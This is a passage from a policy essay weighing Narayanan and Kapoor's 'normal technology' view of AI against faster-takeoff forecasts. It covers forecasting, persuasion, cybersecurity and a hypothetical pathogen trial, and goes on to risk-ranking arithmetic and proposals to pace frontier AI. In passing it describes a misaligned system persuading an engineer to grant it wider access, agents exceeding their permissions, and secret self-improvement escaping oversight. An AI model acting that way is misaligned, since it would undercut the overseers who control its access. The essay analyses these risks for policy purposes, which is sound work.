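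Narayanan told Cotra that watching companies this closely would help to keep progress continuous, because everyone else would see the change coming. So the same data could make him less confident that change will be slow, but more confident that there will be a warning. The warning matters more for the ranking, because people are more likely to keep control of a system if they know what it is already doing.

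Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that they had seen no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks, even where regulation did not prevent it. This still seems true in most of the economy. Lambert observes that AI has given most people no very tangible new goods and thinks the revolution it has started could take a century. AI research is the obvious exception, because it is consequential, lightly regulated and changing fast. If it counts as an example, this condition is also partly met.

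Narayanan made a more precise claim to test in his keynote. He said that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working on high-stakes tasks, and running automatically. Claude's research work is general-purpose and high-stakes, but people still supervise it. Dots are general-purpose and largely automatic, and most of what they do is low-stakes, although one with access to a person's email and bank card could do that person real damage. An agent that clearly had all three properties for months without a serious failure would contradict this claim.

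### Forecasting elections

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions in the essay so that readers could tell whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. They chose forecasting and persuasion because both are prominent in hopes and fears about AI, and because they think trained people already do both nearly as well as possible. Computers win at chess by calculating faster, but they argue that speed helps much less in forecasting because chance determines much of the outcome. In the keynote, Narayanan compared many tasks to predicting the weather a year ahead, which is impossible for anyone because weather is chaotic.

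Their first prediction is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially people working in teams with simple automated tools. Alexander objected that human brains evolved on the savannah, under no pressure to forecast elections accurately, so there is no reason to think people have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the 2025 guide that human ability isn't fixed by biology. Better polling, training and tools, including AI, improve human forecasts.

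This is a fair reply to an argument about brains, but it makes the prediction harder to test. If the human team may use the AI it is competing against, it can copy the AI's answer whenever it has nothing to add. The essay allowed only "simple" tools, and it is unclear whether a chatbot that reads a thousand news articles is one. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely actually happen.

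A fair contest would also need many questions. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average of (p − x)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose an AI beats a team by 0.01 on average, and the difference between them typically varies by 0.1 from one question to the next. The AI's lead would reach twice its standard error after about 400 independent questions. Elections held on the same day aren't independent, because polls often miss in the same direction in many places.

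Williams notes that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025, which left the forecasters with a Brier score of about 0.95 on that question. This suggests that people forecast technology much less accurately than is possible, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about geopolitics. Their forecasting condition is close to untestable as worded.

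### Persuasion and self-interest

The second prediction is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. Hackenburg and colleagues came close to testing this in June 2026, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

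Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated results like this in their essay when they discussed an earlier study in which participants could donate a £20 bonus to charity. They pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily. Someone who donates after a good conversation may be glad to have done it. The same is true of the donations that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, so these don't show that AI could talk people into seriously harming themselves.

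But half of the prediction now looks wrong, so the condition is partly met. Debate champions and professional canvassers are trained humans, and an advantage of nearly three to one over them is hard to reconcile with the idea that trained humans are close to the limit of persuasion. The prediction can now be defended only for persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can't ethically test that by talking people out of their life savings, so the evidence would probably have to come from real frauds.

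Evidence about superhuman persuasion also matters more to the ranking than most of the other evidence. The essay expresses the most confidence that people can control AI "if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern". But a misaligned system in a company might not need superhuman persuasion to get an engineer to give it wider access. The engineer might think the extra access would save everyone time, and wouldn't need to act against their own interests, so a system that was very good at ordinary persuasion could convince them.

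AI persuasion seems to be much weaker when it is hidden. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by about one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. This is reassuring about secret propaganda, but less so about an agent that openly asks for more access and gives good reasons.

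### Hackers and defenders

Cotra asked Narayanan whether some AI abilities might be too dangerous to develop without years of preparation. He said he would be convinced that such abilities existed if the balance in computer security shifted towards attackers as AI improved. In that case, he said, it might be time to consider "where to apply the brakes". In April 2025 he saw no sign of this in any field and thought the state of computer security was pretty good.

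Narayanan expects AI to help defenders because they can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before anyone attacks. Critics often object that a defender has to protect a million weak points while an attacker needs only one. Narayanan thinks they overlook that well-run systems have several layers of defence and that defenders can automate their searches too.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In April Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Williams reports that AI found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software during the year. Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage at finding them was unclear.

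That difference favors attackers, because they have to write a program that exploits a flaw, while defenders can repair the flaw without one. If AI improves faster at exploiting flaws than at finding them, attackers gain more than defenders from a model that is available to everyone. Defenders had the model first in the spring only because Anthropic decided to hold it back. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay that policymakers should reject nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who has powerful AI. The defenders' temporary head start was a mild, voluntary form of nonproliferation, and it seems to have been useful.

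A harder test came in October, when PHP's developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws in the programming language, which an estimated 70% of websites use. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* reports that news of the flaws leaked early and that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the patches came out, attacks had worked against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no mass exploitation.

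Defenders found the flaws first, as Narayanan would predict. But they also had to install the repairs, and attackers can use a published repair to locate the flaw. If site owners need five days to install a repair and attackers need ten to write a working attack, most sites are safe in time. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, those same sites are exposed for four days.

One episode can't show which way the balance is moving. Narayanan would like to measure it with contests between automated attackers and defenders, and cited the Cyber Grand Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its automated defenders had to protect complex systems continuously and respond in seconds. It ended in 2016, and as far as Narayanan knew, nobody had repeated it. The condition is unmet for now, but largely because nobody measures the balance well enough to know.

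### Novices and a pathogen

Narayanan came closest to accepting a pause in AI development when discussing biology. Cotra described a randomised trial in which AI gave ordinary high school students exact instructions for making smallpox, including how to order the DNA and get past the suppliers' identity checks. Narayanan first replied, with low confidence, that governments should screen materials and improve those checks, and that a pause would be one of the least effective responses.

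Cotra then supposed that the trial came as a complete surprise, before anyone had improved the checks. Narayanan accepted that "some version of a pause" might then be warranted, but only if the evidence was compelling and a pause would keep the ability away from attackers. If anyone could download an open model nearly as good, a pause at the leading companies would achieve little. He was unwilling to restrict open models in advance to preserve this option, because he thought governments would lose legitimacy if they limited people's freedom in order to prevent speculative risks.

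Nobody has published a result like the one Cotra described, and nobody could ethically run the trial in that form. Researchers would have to use a harmless organism or test separate steps, and then argue about how far the result applied to smallpox.

A trial in which every novice failed would also be less reassuring than it sounds. If none of 100 participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of participants). If ten would-be mass murderers each had a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. Real attackers face obstacles that volunteers don't, such as the police, so the real risk would be lower. But misuse could still rank first at a success rate too low for a small trial to rule out.

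### Should a breakthrough change anyone's mind?

In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers that many people's disappointment with GPT-5 was no reason to move towards their view. By the same logic, they added, a new breakthrough "announced tomorrow" would be no reason to move away from it. This is surprising given the conditions above.

The remark is right about some breakthroughs. Evidence should change a person's mind only if one view makes it more likely than the other does. Suppose a reader is 80% confident in the normal technology view and 20% confident in *AI 2027*. If both views give a 90% chance that some model will break a benchmark record this year, the record changes nothing. But suppose a good personal assistant by 2026 had a 30% chance on the normal technology view and a 90% chance on the other. Once it appears, the reader's confidence in the normal technology view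 should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 57%

A second, independent finding of the same strength would reduce it to about 31%. So one of what Narayanan calls a big shift might still leave his view more likely than not, but two would not. But real findings often share a cause. One improvement in reliability might produce both a good assistant and a good shopping agent, and the two should then count as little more than one piece of evidence.

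The guide's remark is too strong as a general rule. Narayanan told Cotra it would count against his view if skills learned in games transferred to open-ended work, which would be a breakthrough in AI's abilities. An AI that clearly beat the best human forecasters would also count against it. He and Kapoor also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) into an early warning system that would identify when agents cross the ability thresholds needed for transformative effects in particular fields. They write that this will "much more acutely stress our theses".

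In *at a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, the subtitle of a May 2025 piece reads "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". That position can be reconciled with HAL's warnings if crossing a threshold makes a large effect possible but not quick. The warnings would then test the normal technology view. If agents crossed a threshold in law, for example, and law firms still changed only slowly, the view would gain support. If the firms changed within a year, it would lose some.

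Recursive self-improvement is the breakthrough on which Narayanan and Kapoor's statements differ most. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan's view that it would not be an exception to the usual patterns of technological change, yet Narayanan and Kapoor have also conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. These statements are compatible, because they can expect their view to survive recursive self-improvement and still think that if it fails, this will probably be the reason. AI still doesn't run the whole cycle of research by itself, so the condition has not been met.

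Narayanan was still making the case in October 2026, on The Ezra Klein Show episode *Intelligence Isn't Power*, that AI is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies for people to learn from them.

### Other sceptics about speed

Lambert offers a more detailed test for self-improvement in *Lossy self-improvement*. Models must be able to keep improving themselves, each generation must produce larger improvements than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it runs. Lambert expects friction to prevent this, with progress closer to linear than exponential even as models become central to AI development. Steadily growing gains over several generations, without a matching increase in computing power, would count against this forecast. Even without exponential progress, Lambert expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years.

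Williams calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". He accepts that AI is improving rapidly and could in principle match human abilities, but doubts that self-improvement, superintelligence and a transformed world are all imminent. One reason is that predicting the largest and fastest change in human history is an extraordinary claim, which needs extraordinary evidence. But he thinks that no sceptical argument is conclusive, and that this should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

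According to Williams, the best sceptical arguments show at most that the other camp is wrong about speed and scale, not direction. A sceptic of this kind could respond to faster progress by moving their forecast earlier, without changing their worldview. They also have no automatic reason to put systemic harms first, since a later date may only mean more time to prepare for a loss of control.

### What would change the ranking

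Most of the findings that Narayanan and Kapoor have said would change their minds are about how soon AI will become useful. Fewer bear directly on whether people can control it or prevent its misuse.

| Finding | Status in late 2026 | What it would mainly change |
|---|---|---|
| A personal assistant works out of the box | Partly met | Forecast |
| An agent is reliable but too expensive | Unmet | Forecast |
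| Skills transfer from games or simulations | Untestable from outside | Framework |
| Companies give AI broad authority | Partly met | Framework and ranking |
| AI spreads fast in consequential tasks | Partly met, if AI research counts | Framework |
| AI beats trained forecasters | Untestable as worded | Framework |
| AI persuades people against their own interests | Partly met | Ranking |
| The cyber balance shifts to attackers | Unmet, but poorly measured | Ranking |
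| AI guides novices to a pathogen | Unmet | Ranking |
| AI achieves recursive self-improvement | Unmet | All three |

The last column is a judgement, since Narayanan and Kapoor haven't said which findings would make them put catastrophic risks first. Even the pathogen trial might not change their ranking. If governments could stop attackers by screening DNA orders, Narayanan could accept the trial's result, support screening and keep his ranking. The result would reverse the ranking only if such defences also failed or came too late.

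None of the findings has a numerical threshold. The assistant and strong AGI both have dates, but Narayanan hasn't said how reliable the assistant must be, or whether AI would have broad authority in a company if it led 26% of the research or only if it led 80%. In the essay, he and Kapoor say that they are describing what they see as the median outcome and haven't tried to quantify probabilities.

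They could set triggers without estimating how likely a catastrophe is. To test the forecast about agents, an independent group might give an assistant 1,000 varied bookings and require it to complete 990 without a serious error. To test the ranking, it would be more useful to count how often AI agents exceed their permissions and how often monitoring stops them before they affect anyone outside the company. By that measure, the July break-in at Hugging Face would have counted as a failure.

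Fixing the numbers in advance would also answer the common complaint about moving the goalposts. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI benchmarks to false summits, where climbers reach what they thought was the top and then see a higher peak behind it. They say that setting a new benchmark looks like moving the goalposts but should be expected when tests are so hard to design. That is reasonable for benchmarks. But if they also treat each condition for changing their minds as a false summit once it is met, no evidence could count against their view.

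## How should priorities be set while the speed is unknown?

Governments and funders have to divide their money before anyone knows when strong AGI will arrive or how fast AI will improve afterwards. They can still identify which unknowns would change the ranking of the risks, and which work has to start before those unknowns are resolved.

### A worked comparison

All the numbers in this example are invented. Over the next ten years, systemic harms cause society 1 unit of loss, and a catastrophe, if there is one, causes 50. The chance that strong AGI arrives in that time is *p*, and the chance that it leads to a catastrophe if it arrives is *q*. The expected loss from catastrophe is therefore 50*pq*, and catastrophic risks rank first when this exceeds the 1 unit lost to systemic harms.

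| Situation | p | q | 50pq | Systemic loss | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI unlikely, control poor | 5% | 10% | 0.25 | 1 | Systemic harms |
| Strong AGI likely, control poor | 50% | 10% | 2.5 | 1 | Catastrophic risks |
| Strong AGI likely, control good | 50% | 1% | 0.25 | 1 | Systemic harms |
| Strong AGI likely, control poor, rapid change triples systemic loss | 50% | 10% | 2.5 | 3 | Systemic harms |

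Timelines mainly affect *p*. A forecast that puts strong AGI twenty years earlier might raise *p* from 5% to 50%, which is enough to put catastrophic risks first. Takeoff speed mainly affects *q*, because a slow takeoff gives people time to notice and correct failures. If that cuts *q* from 10% to 1%, systemic harms come first again, even with the same arrival date.

The last row depends on when the extra systemic harm happens. The loss is 3 units if rapid progress causes that harm even without reaching strong AGI, for instance through layoffs along the way. If the loss triples only when strong AGI arrives, it is equally likely to be 3 units or 1. The average is then 2, which is less than 2.5, so catastrophic risks stay first.

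The formula also leaves out catastrophes that don't need strong AGI. If terrorists using weaker AI had a 2% chance of doing 50 units of damage during the decade, that would add 1 unit of expected damage, as much as all the systemic harms in the first three rows.

People who agree on every forecast can still disagree about the ranking, because they may not accept the figure of 50. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some people consider extinction unfathomably bad because it would prevent all the lives that might otherwise follow. Someone who replaced 50 with 5,000 for that reason would put catastrophic risks first even in the first row, by 25 to 1.

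### Starting before the warning

If a defence takes three years to build and clear warning of the danger comes one year ahead, work has to start two years before the warning. For a danger in 2032, that means starting in 2029, when the evidence is still weak and experts still disagree. A government that waits for clear warning in 2031 will be a third of the way through building the defence when the danger arrives.

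It can be right to start work on defences against catastrophic risks even if those risks rank second. In the third row of the table, the expected loss from catastrophe is only 0.25 units, a quarter of the loss from systemic harms. But a defence that halved *q* would save 0.125 units, so it would be worth building at a cost of 0.05 units.

Systemic harms also take time to address. A country can't rebuild a free press within a year of noticing that most of its newspapers have closed.

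Besides antibiotic resistance, Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project list other problems that earlier generations left too late. Nuclear power could do a lot to limit climate change, but a full return to it might now take decades. Most people can't afford a house in major cities, which should have started building more homes long ago. Alexander and his colleagues write that even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that superintelligence is far off, it will be a problem for today's children. They chose these examples with hindsight, and nobody keeps a similar list of preparations that turned out to be useless. Still, the examples show that a long timeline is a poor reason to delay work that takes decades.

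### The objection to risk probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of setting priorities because they think estimates of AI risk have no real foundation. The table seems to strengthen their objection, since changing *q* from 10% to 1% reverses the order, and forecasters often disagree by more than that.

Narayanan and Kapoor add in the Knight essay that the probabilities aren't the only problem, because nobody knows how much a policy would help, or whether it would help at all. For example, nobody can reliably measure the benefits people would lose if a government restricted access to AI, and they think such restrictions might make catastrophes more likely. They also think a government loses legitimacy if it limits people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to develop a model raises this problem, but funding research on defences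 doesn't.

Alexander and his colleagues reply that Narayanan and Kapoor apply this standard unevenly. They ask whether a rule against AI entrenching bias and discrimination would meet it, since people disagree about that too. The question is fair, but it would show only that some measures against systemic harms also need a better justification.

A government that spends almost nothing on preventing loss of control is acting as if *pq* were tiny, even if it refuses to write down a number. The formula is more useful for exposing such assumptions than for forecasting. If systemic loss is set at 1 unit, someone who gives strong AGI an even chance of arriving within ten years but still puts systemic harms first must believe that *q* is below 4%. They can then ask what evidence they have that control is that good.

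### Policies for more than one future

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is to choose policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. They put resilience at the centre of this and borrow a definition from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, for whom it is the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They want governments to act before anything goes wrong, but with the aim of limiting damage, because they doubt that anyone can identify AI's risks reliably before people use it. They divide the policies into four classes:

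| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Protecting society in general | A free press, fair labour markets, other foundations of democracy |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government, international cooperation |
| Defending against AI risks | Early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, incentives for defenders to use AI |
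| Spreading AI and its oversight more widely | Competition between companies, open model releases, several regulators instead of one |

They call the policies in the first three rows "no regret" because these should help however AI develops. Spreading AI more widely helps only if AI is normal technology, and could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend spreading it, but cautiously, while governments become better prepared to change course.

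This is a sensible way to find policies that both camps can support, but it doesn't show how much to spend on each. A dollar for local newspapers and a dollar for early warning systems might both help in every future, but not equally. The four classes leave the ranking to whoever writes the budget.

In 2025, the two camps disagreed about how research funding was divided. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted more funding for risk research that takes the normal technology view seriously. Alexander and his colleagues called this an "astonishing claim", because papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumbered papers on catastrophic misalignment at major AI conferences by at least ten to one. They estimated that all companies worldwide employed about 125 researchers on alignment and extinction risk, while Microsoft alone reported over 400 people working on responsible AI. The figure of 125 is a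 projection from 2022, and a count of researchers doesn't show how many each problem needs. But these counts suggest that catastrophic misalignment was the more neglected subject, so an extra researcher might have achieved more there.

A more serious problem is that governments can't reverse all of these policies. A government that encourages competition and later regrets it can approve a merger, but nobody can recall the copies of a model that a company has let anyone download. Being ready to change course helps little with a decision like that, so it makes sense to demand stronger evidence before releasing the most capable models openly than before appointing a second regulator.

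Alexander and his colleagues also question whether spreading AI widely would help governments respond to surprises. They ask whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that concentration has its own dangers, as with the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread so widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Which arrangement is safer depends on the emergency, because a few large companies are easier to regulate in a crisis, but a single flaw or bad decision at one of them does more damage.

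### Does this leave enough time?

Alexander and his colleagues agree with many of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals and call the pair "maybe 75% allies". They disagree mainly about what to do when measures against different risks conflict. Alexander's group says Narayanan and Kapoor would settle most of these conflicts in favour of worrying less about extinction. The group thinks this could leave the world unprepared for a danger it gets only one chance to handle.

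Governments can begin the "no regret" policies now, so this charge doesn't apply to them. It applies to measures that Narayanan and Kapoor would leave until the evidence changed, such as restricting access to powerful models. An international agreement might take especially long. The first talks on limiting American and Soviet nuclear weapons lasted about two and a half years, even though negotiators had missiles and submarines they could count. If an agreement on AI took as long and the warning came a year before the harm, the agreement would come about eighteen months too late.

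When Cotra and Narayanan debated this kind of worry, Narayanan replied that measurement can provide the warning. If no warning came, he thought, it would probably be because researchers had measured too little or the wrong things. He also argued that trying to keep the world out of all danger can make it more fragile. While weak models are spreading, people can build up defenses, something like an immune system, and strengthen them as the models improve. If restrictions hold for years and then fail, the first model society has to cope with may be very strong.

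The events of July 2026 support Narayanan on measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had been training models for months with access to the message board behind the Hugging Face break-in, and noticed only after the break-in. Better monitoring could have given months of warning. But OpenAI missed the problem even though it had strong reasons to look.

Measurement also shows how much more capable AI must become before a danger arrives, but not how long that will take. If a test can detect a dangerous ability three doublings before it arrives, people have eighteen months to prepare in a slow takeoff where software doubles every six months, but only six weeks in a fast one where it doubles every two weeks. Testing can also fall behind the models. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that METR could no longer measure how well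 models work alone on tasks longer than 13 hours.

So measurement resolves the objection only if it gives governments at least as much warning as they need to prepare. If it gives less, they have to start earlier, find a defence that can be put in place sooner, or slow AI down.

### What both camps already support

The joint statement in Asterisk lists policies that the *AI 2027* camp and Narayanan and Kapoor both supported in November 2025. The list includes research on aligning AI, including ways to read a model's reasoning and to supervise systems on tasks that people find hard to check. Both camps also agree that no current AI should have independent control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies and government decisions. The *AI 2027* signatories add that handing over important decisions may one day make sense, once someone has rigorously shown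 that the AI is safe enough.

Others would help outsiders see what AI companies are doing. The signatories want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine systems during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers and independent researchers. They want governments to hire enough technical experts to follow the industry. They also agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn about its risks by using it and defenders can use it against attacks.

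The last point on the list is about a secret "intelligence explosion", in which a company automates its research and its AI improves very rapidly without outsiders knowing. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this would happen, but they agree that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic and that governments should watch for it. They and the other signatories want companies to quickly tell the public about trends in their models' abilities, the rules they try to instil, their methods of control, and any safety incidents.

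People who put systemic harms first also have good reasons to want this, because a secret lead would also help a company or government concentrate power. A government could therefore start checking for secret leads without settling which risks come first. By this standard, METR's assessment of Anthropic was only a partial success because of the redactions.

The statement doesn't say whether anyone should slow AI down, and this is where the two camps' advice differs most.

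### Speed as a choice

People can change *p* and *q* as well as discover them. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments hadn't acted.

The plan depends on the United States and China agreeing to a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would improve their AI slowly, without racing one another in secret. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders could check their work. His co-author Larsen wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

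The hope behind the plan is that the extra time would also reduce systemic harms, including concentrated power and mass unemployment. But in the scenario, as Rodriguez and Cox summarize it for the Effective Altruism Forum, only 8% of Americans are still in paid work by the mid-2030s. People might live well on a dividend from the new wealth, but nearly everyone would depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about citizens whom the state no longer needs would apply even if the slowdown worked.

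The plan could also unintentionally concentrate power. A commenter on the announcement asked why a government, once convinced of the danger, wouldn't simply take over the AI companies.

Later that month, employees of the leading AI companies made a more modest request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They want the option of slowing down later. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

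The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when companies develop AI above a stated level of ability, either in one country or worldwide. Pacing differs from a pause. Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking, and pacing to not attaching a rocket that would take a car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. Dean Ball of OpenAI, another signatory, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still faster than today's.

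Mowshowitz thinks most sincere disagreements about pacing come from different expectations of speed. People who don't expect a fast takeoff see only a proposal to interfere with a useful technology. But they lose little if governments develop tools for a slowdown that never get used, as long as the tools don't restrict anyone in the meantime. Developing them would also help governments follow Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to be ready to change course, since a government with no way to verify a slowdown can't switch to one quickly.

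### Why companies don't slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which, whatever the other side does, each side does better by racing, but both would be better off if neither raced.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that the companies aren't in this situation. The answer depends on how dangerous racing has become. To use invented numbers again, suppose a company gains 1 unit by staying in the race and would lose 50 in a catastrophe. If racing adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, the average loss is 0.5 units, which is less than the gain, so racing is worth it. If it adds five percentage points, the average loss is 2.5 units, and the company should stop even if its rivals don't. Irving thinks the companies have reached that point. Mowshowitz,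 who reports the argument, wasn't yet persuaded in August but had become less sure.

Countries face a similar problem. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," a US Treasury official said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The official may be right about one country pausing alone, but that isn't an argument against a deal that binds both the US and China.

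Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection in the Knight essay, which is that limiting who can build powerful AI would take unprecedented international coordination, and that monitoring data centres would become harder as training got cheaper. This is a serious problem for a slowdown lasting until 2040, but it matters less for one lasting a year or two, because the most capable systems would probably still need very large data centres during that time.

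Governments have already slowed some releases. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But holding back a release doesn't stop a company from using the model for its own research. It may also give the public less warning, because people can't learn from using the model.

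Companies have also promised to stop under certain conditions. In a letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded OpenAI that it had promised in 2025 to halt development if its AI reached a "critical" level of ability without strong safeguards. OpenAI applied that label to its Astra model, locked the model down and took extra precautions. But Mowshowitz writes that the company had no interest in an extended pause and still planned to release the model soon.

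### How much time would a slowdown buy?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He had called for slower development in a September essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its models, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

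The effect on when dangerous AI arrives is probably much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, puts the median delay at two to three days. That is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continue in the meantime.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei proposed that companies eventually wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested this idea in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. The total delay is longer than 60 days, presumably because the company has to wait again after each new model. But it is still short, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

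Limiting the computing power used for capabilities research would do more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that independent auditors check how each company uses its chips, and that companies move most of their chips from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its computing power in capabilities research, and they estimate the effect of capping that share at 15% from January 2027.

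| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before research use | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait before research use | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About 1 year | Intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |
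| US–China agreement in *AI 2040* | 10 years | Superintelligence | AI Futures Project |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, and the ten years in the last row are the plan's target, not an estimate of what an agreement would achieve. All the figures come from the AI Futures Project or its model, which failed to predict the pace of progress in 2026. Even so, the differences are so large that the order is probably right.

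In the earlier example, preparation took three years and the warning came one year ahead, so a government that waited for the warning would need two more years. Anthropic's measures would provide a few weeks of that time, and the cap on computing power would provide about one year. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States probably could not slow down for two years by itself without losing its lead.

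Lifland concludes that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an international deal. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

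These criticisms judge the measures only by how much delay they cause. Better security could reduce *q* even if it didn't delay anything, because thieves who stole a model's weights could run it without its developer's safeguards. Roger Dearnaley, replying to StanislavKrym's post, also points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

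In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist David Karpf (2026) doubts that the companies should be setting the pace. He observes that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Amodei had compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to the supervision of banks. Karpf replies that banks obey their supervisors because the government can punish them. METR has no such power, and Hammond notes that no American law explicitly forbids a company from letting AI improve itself indefinitely.
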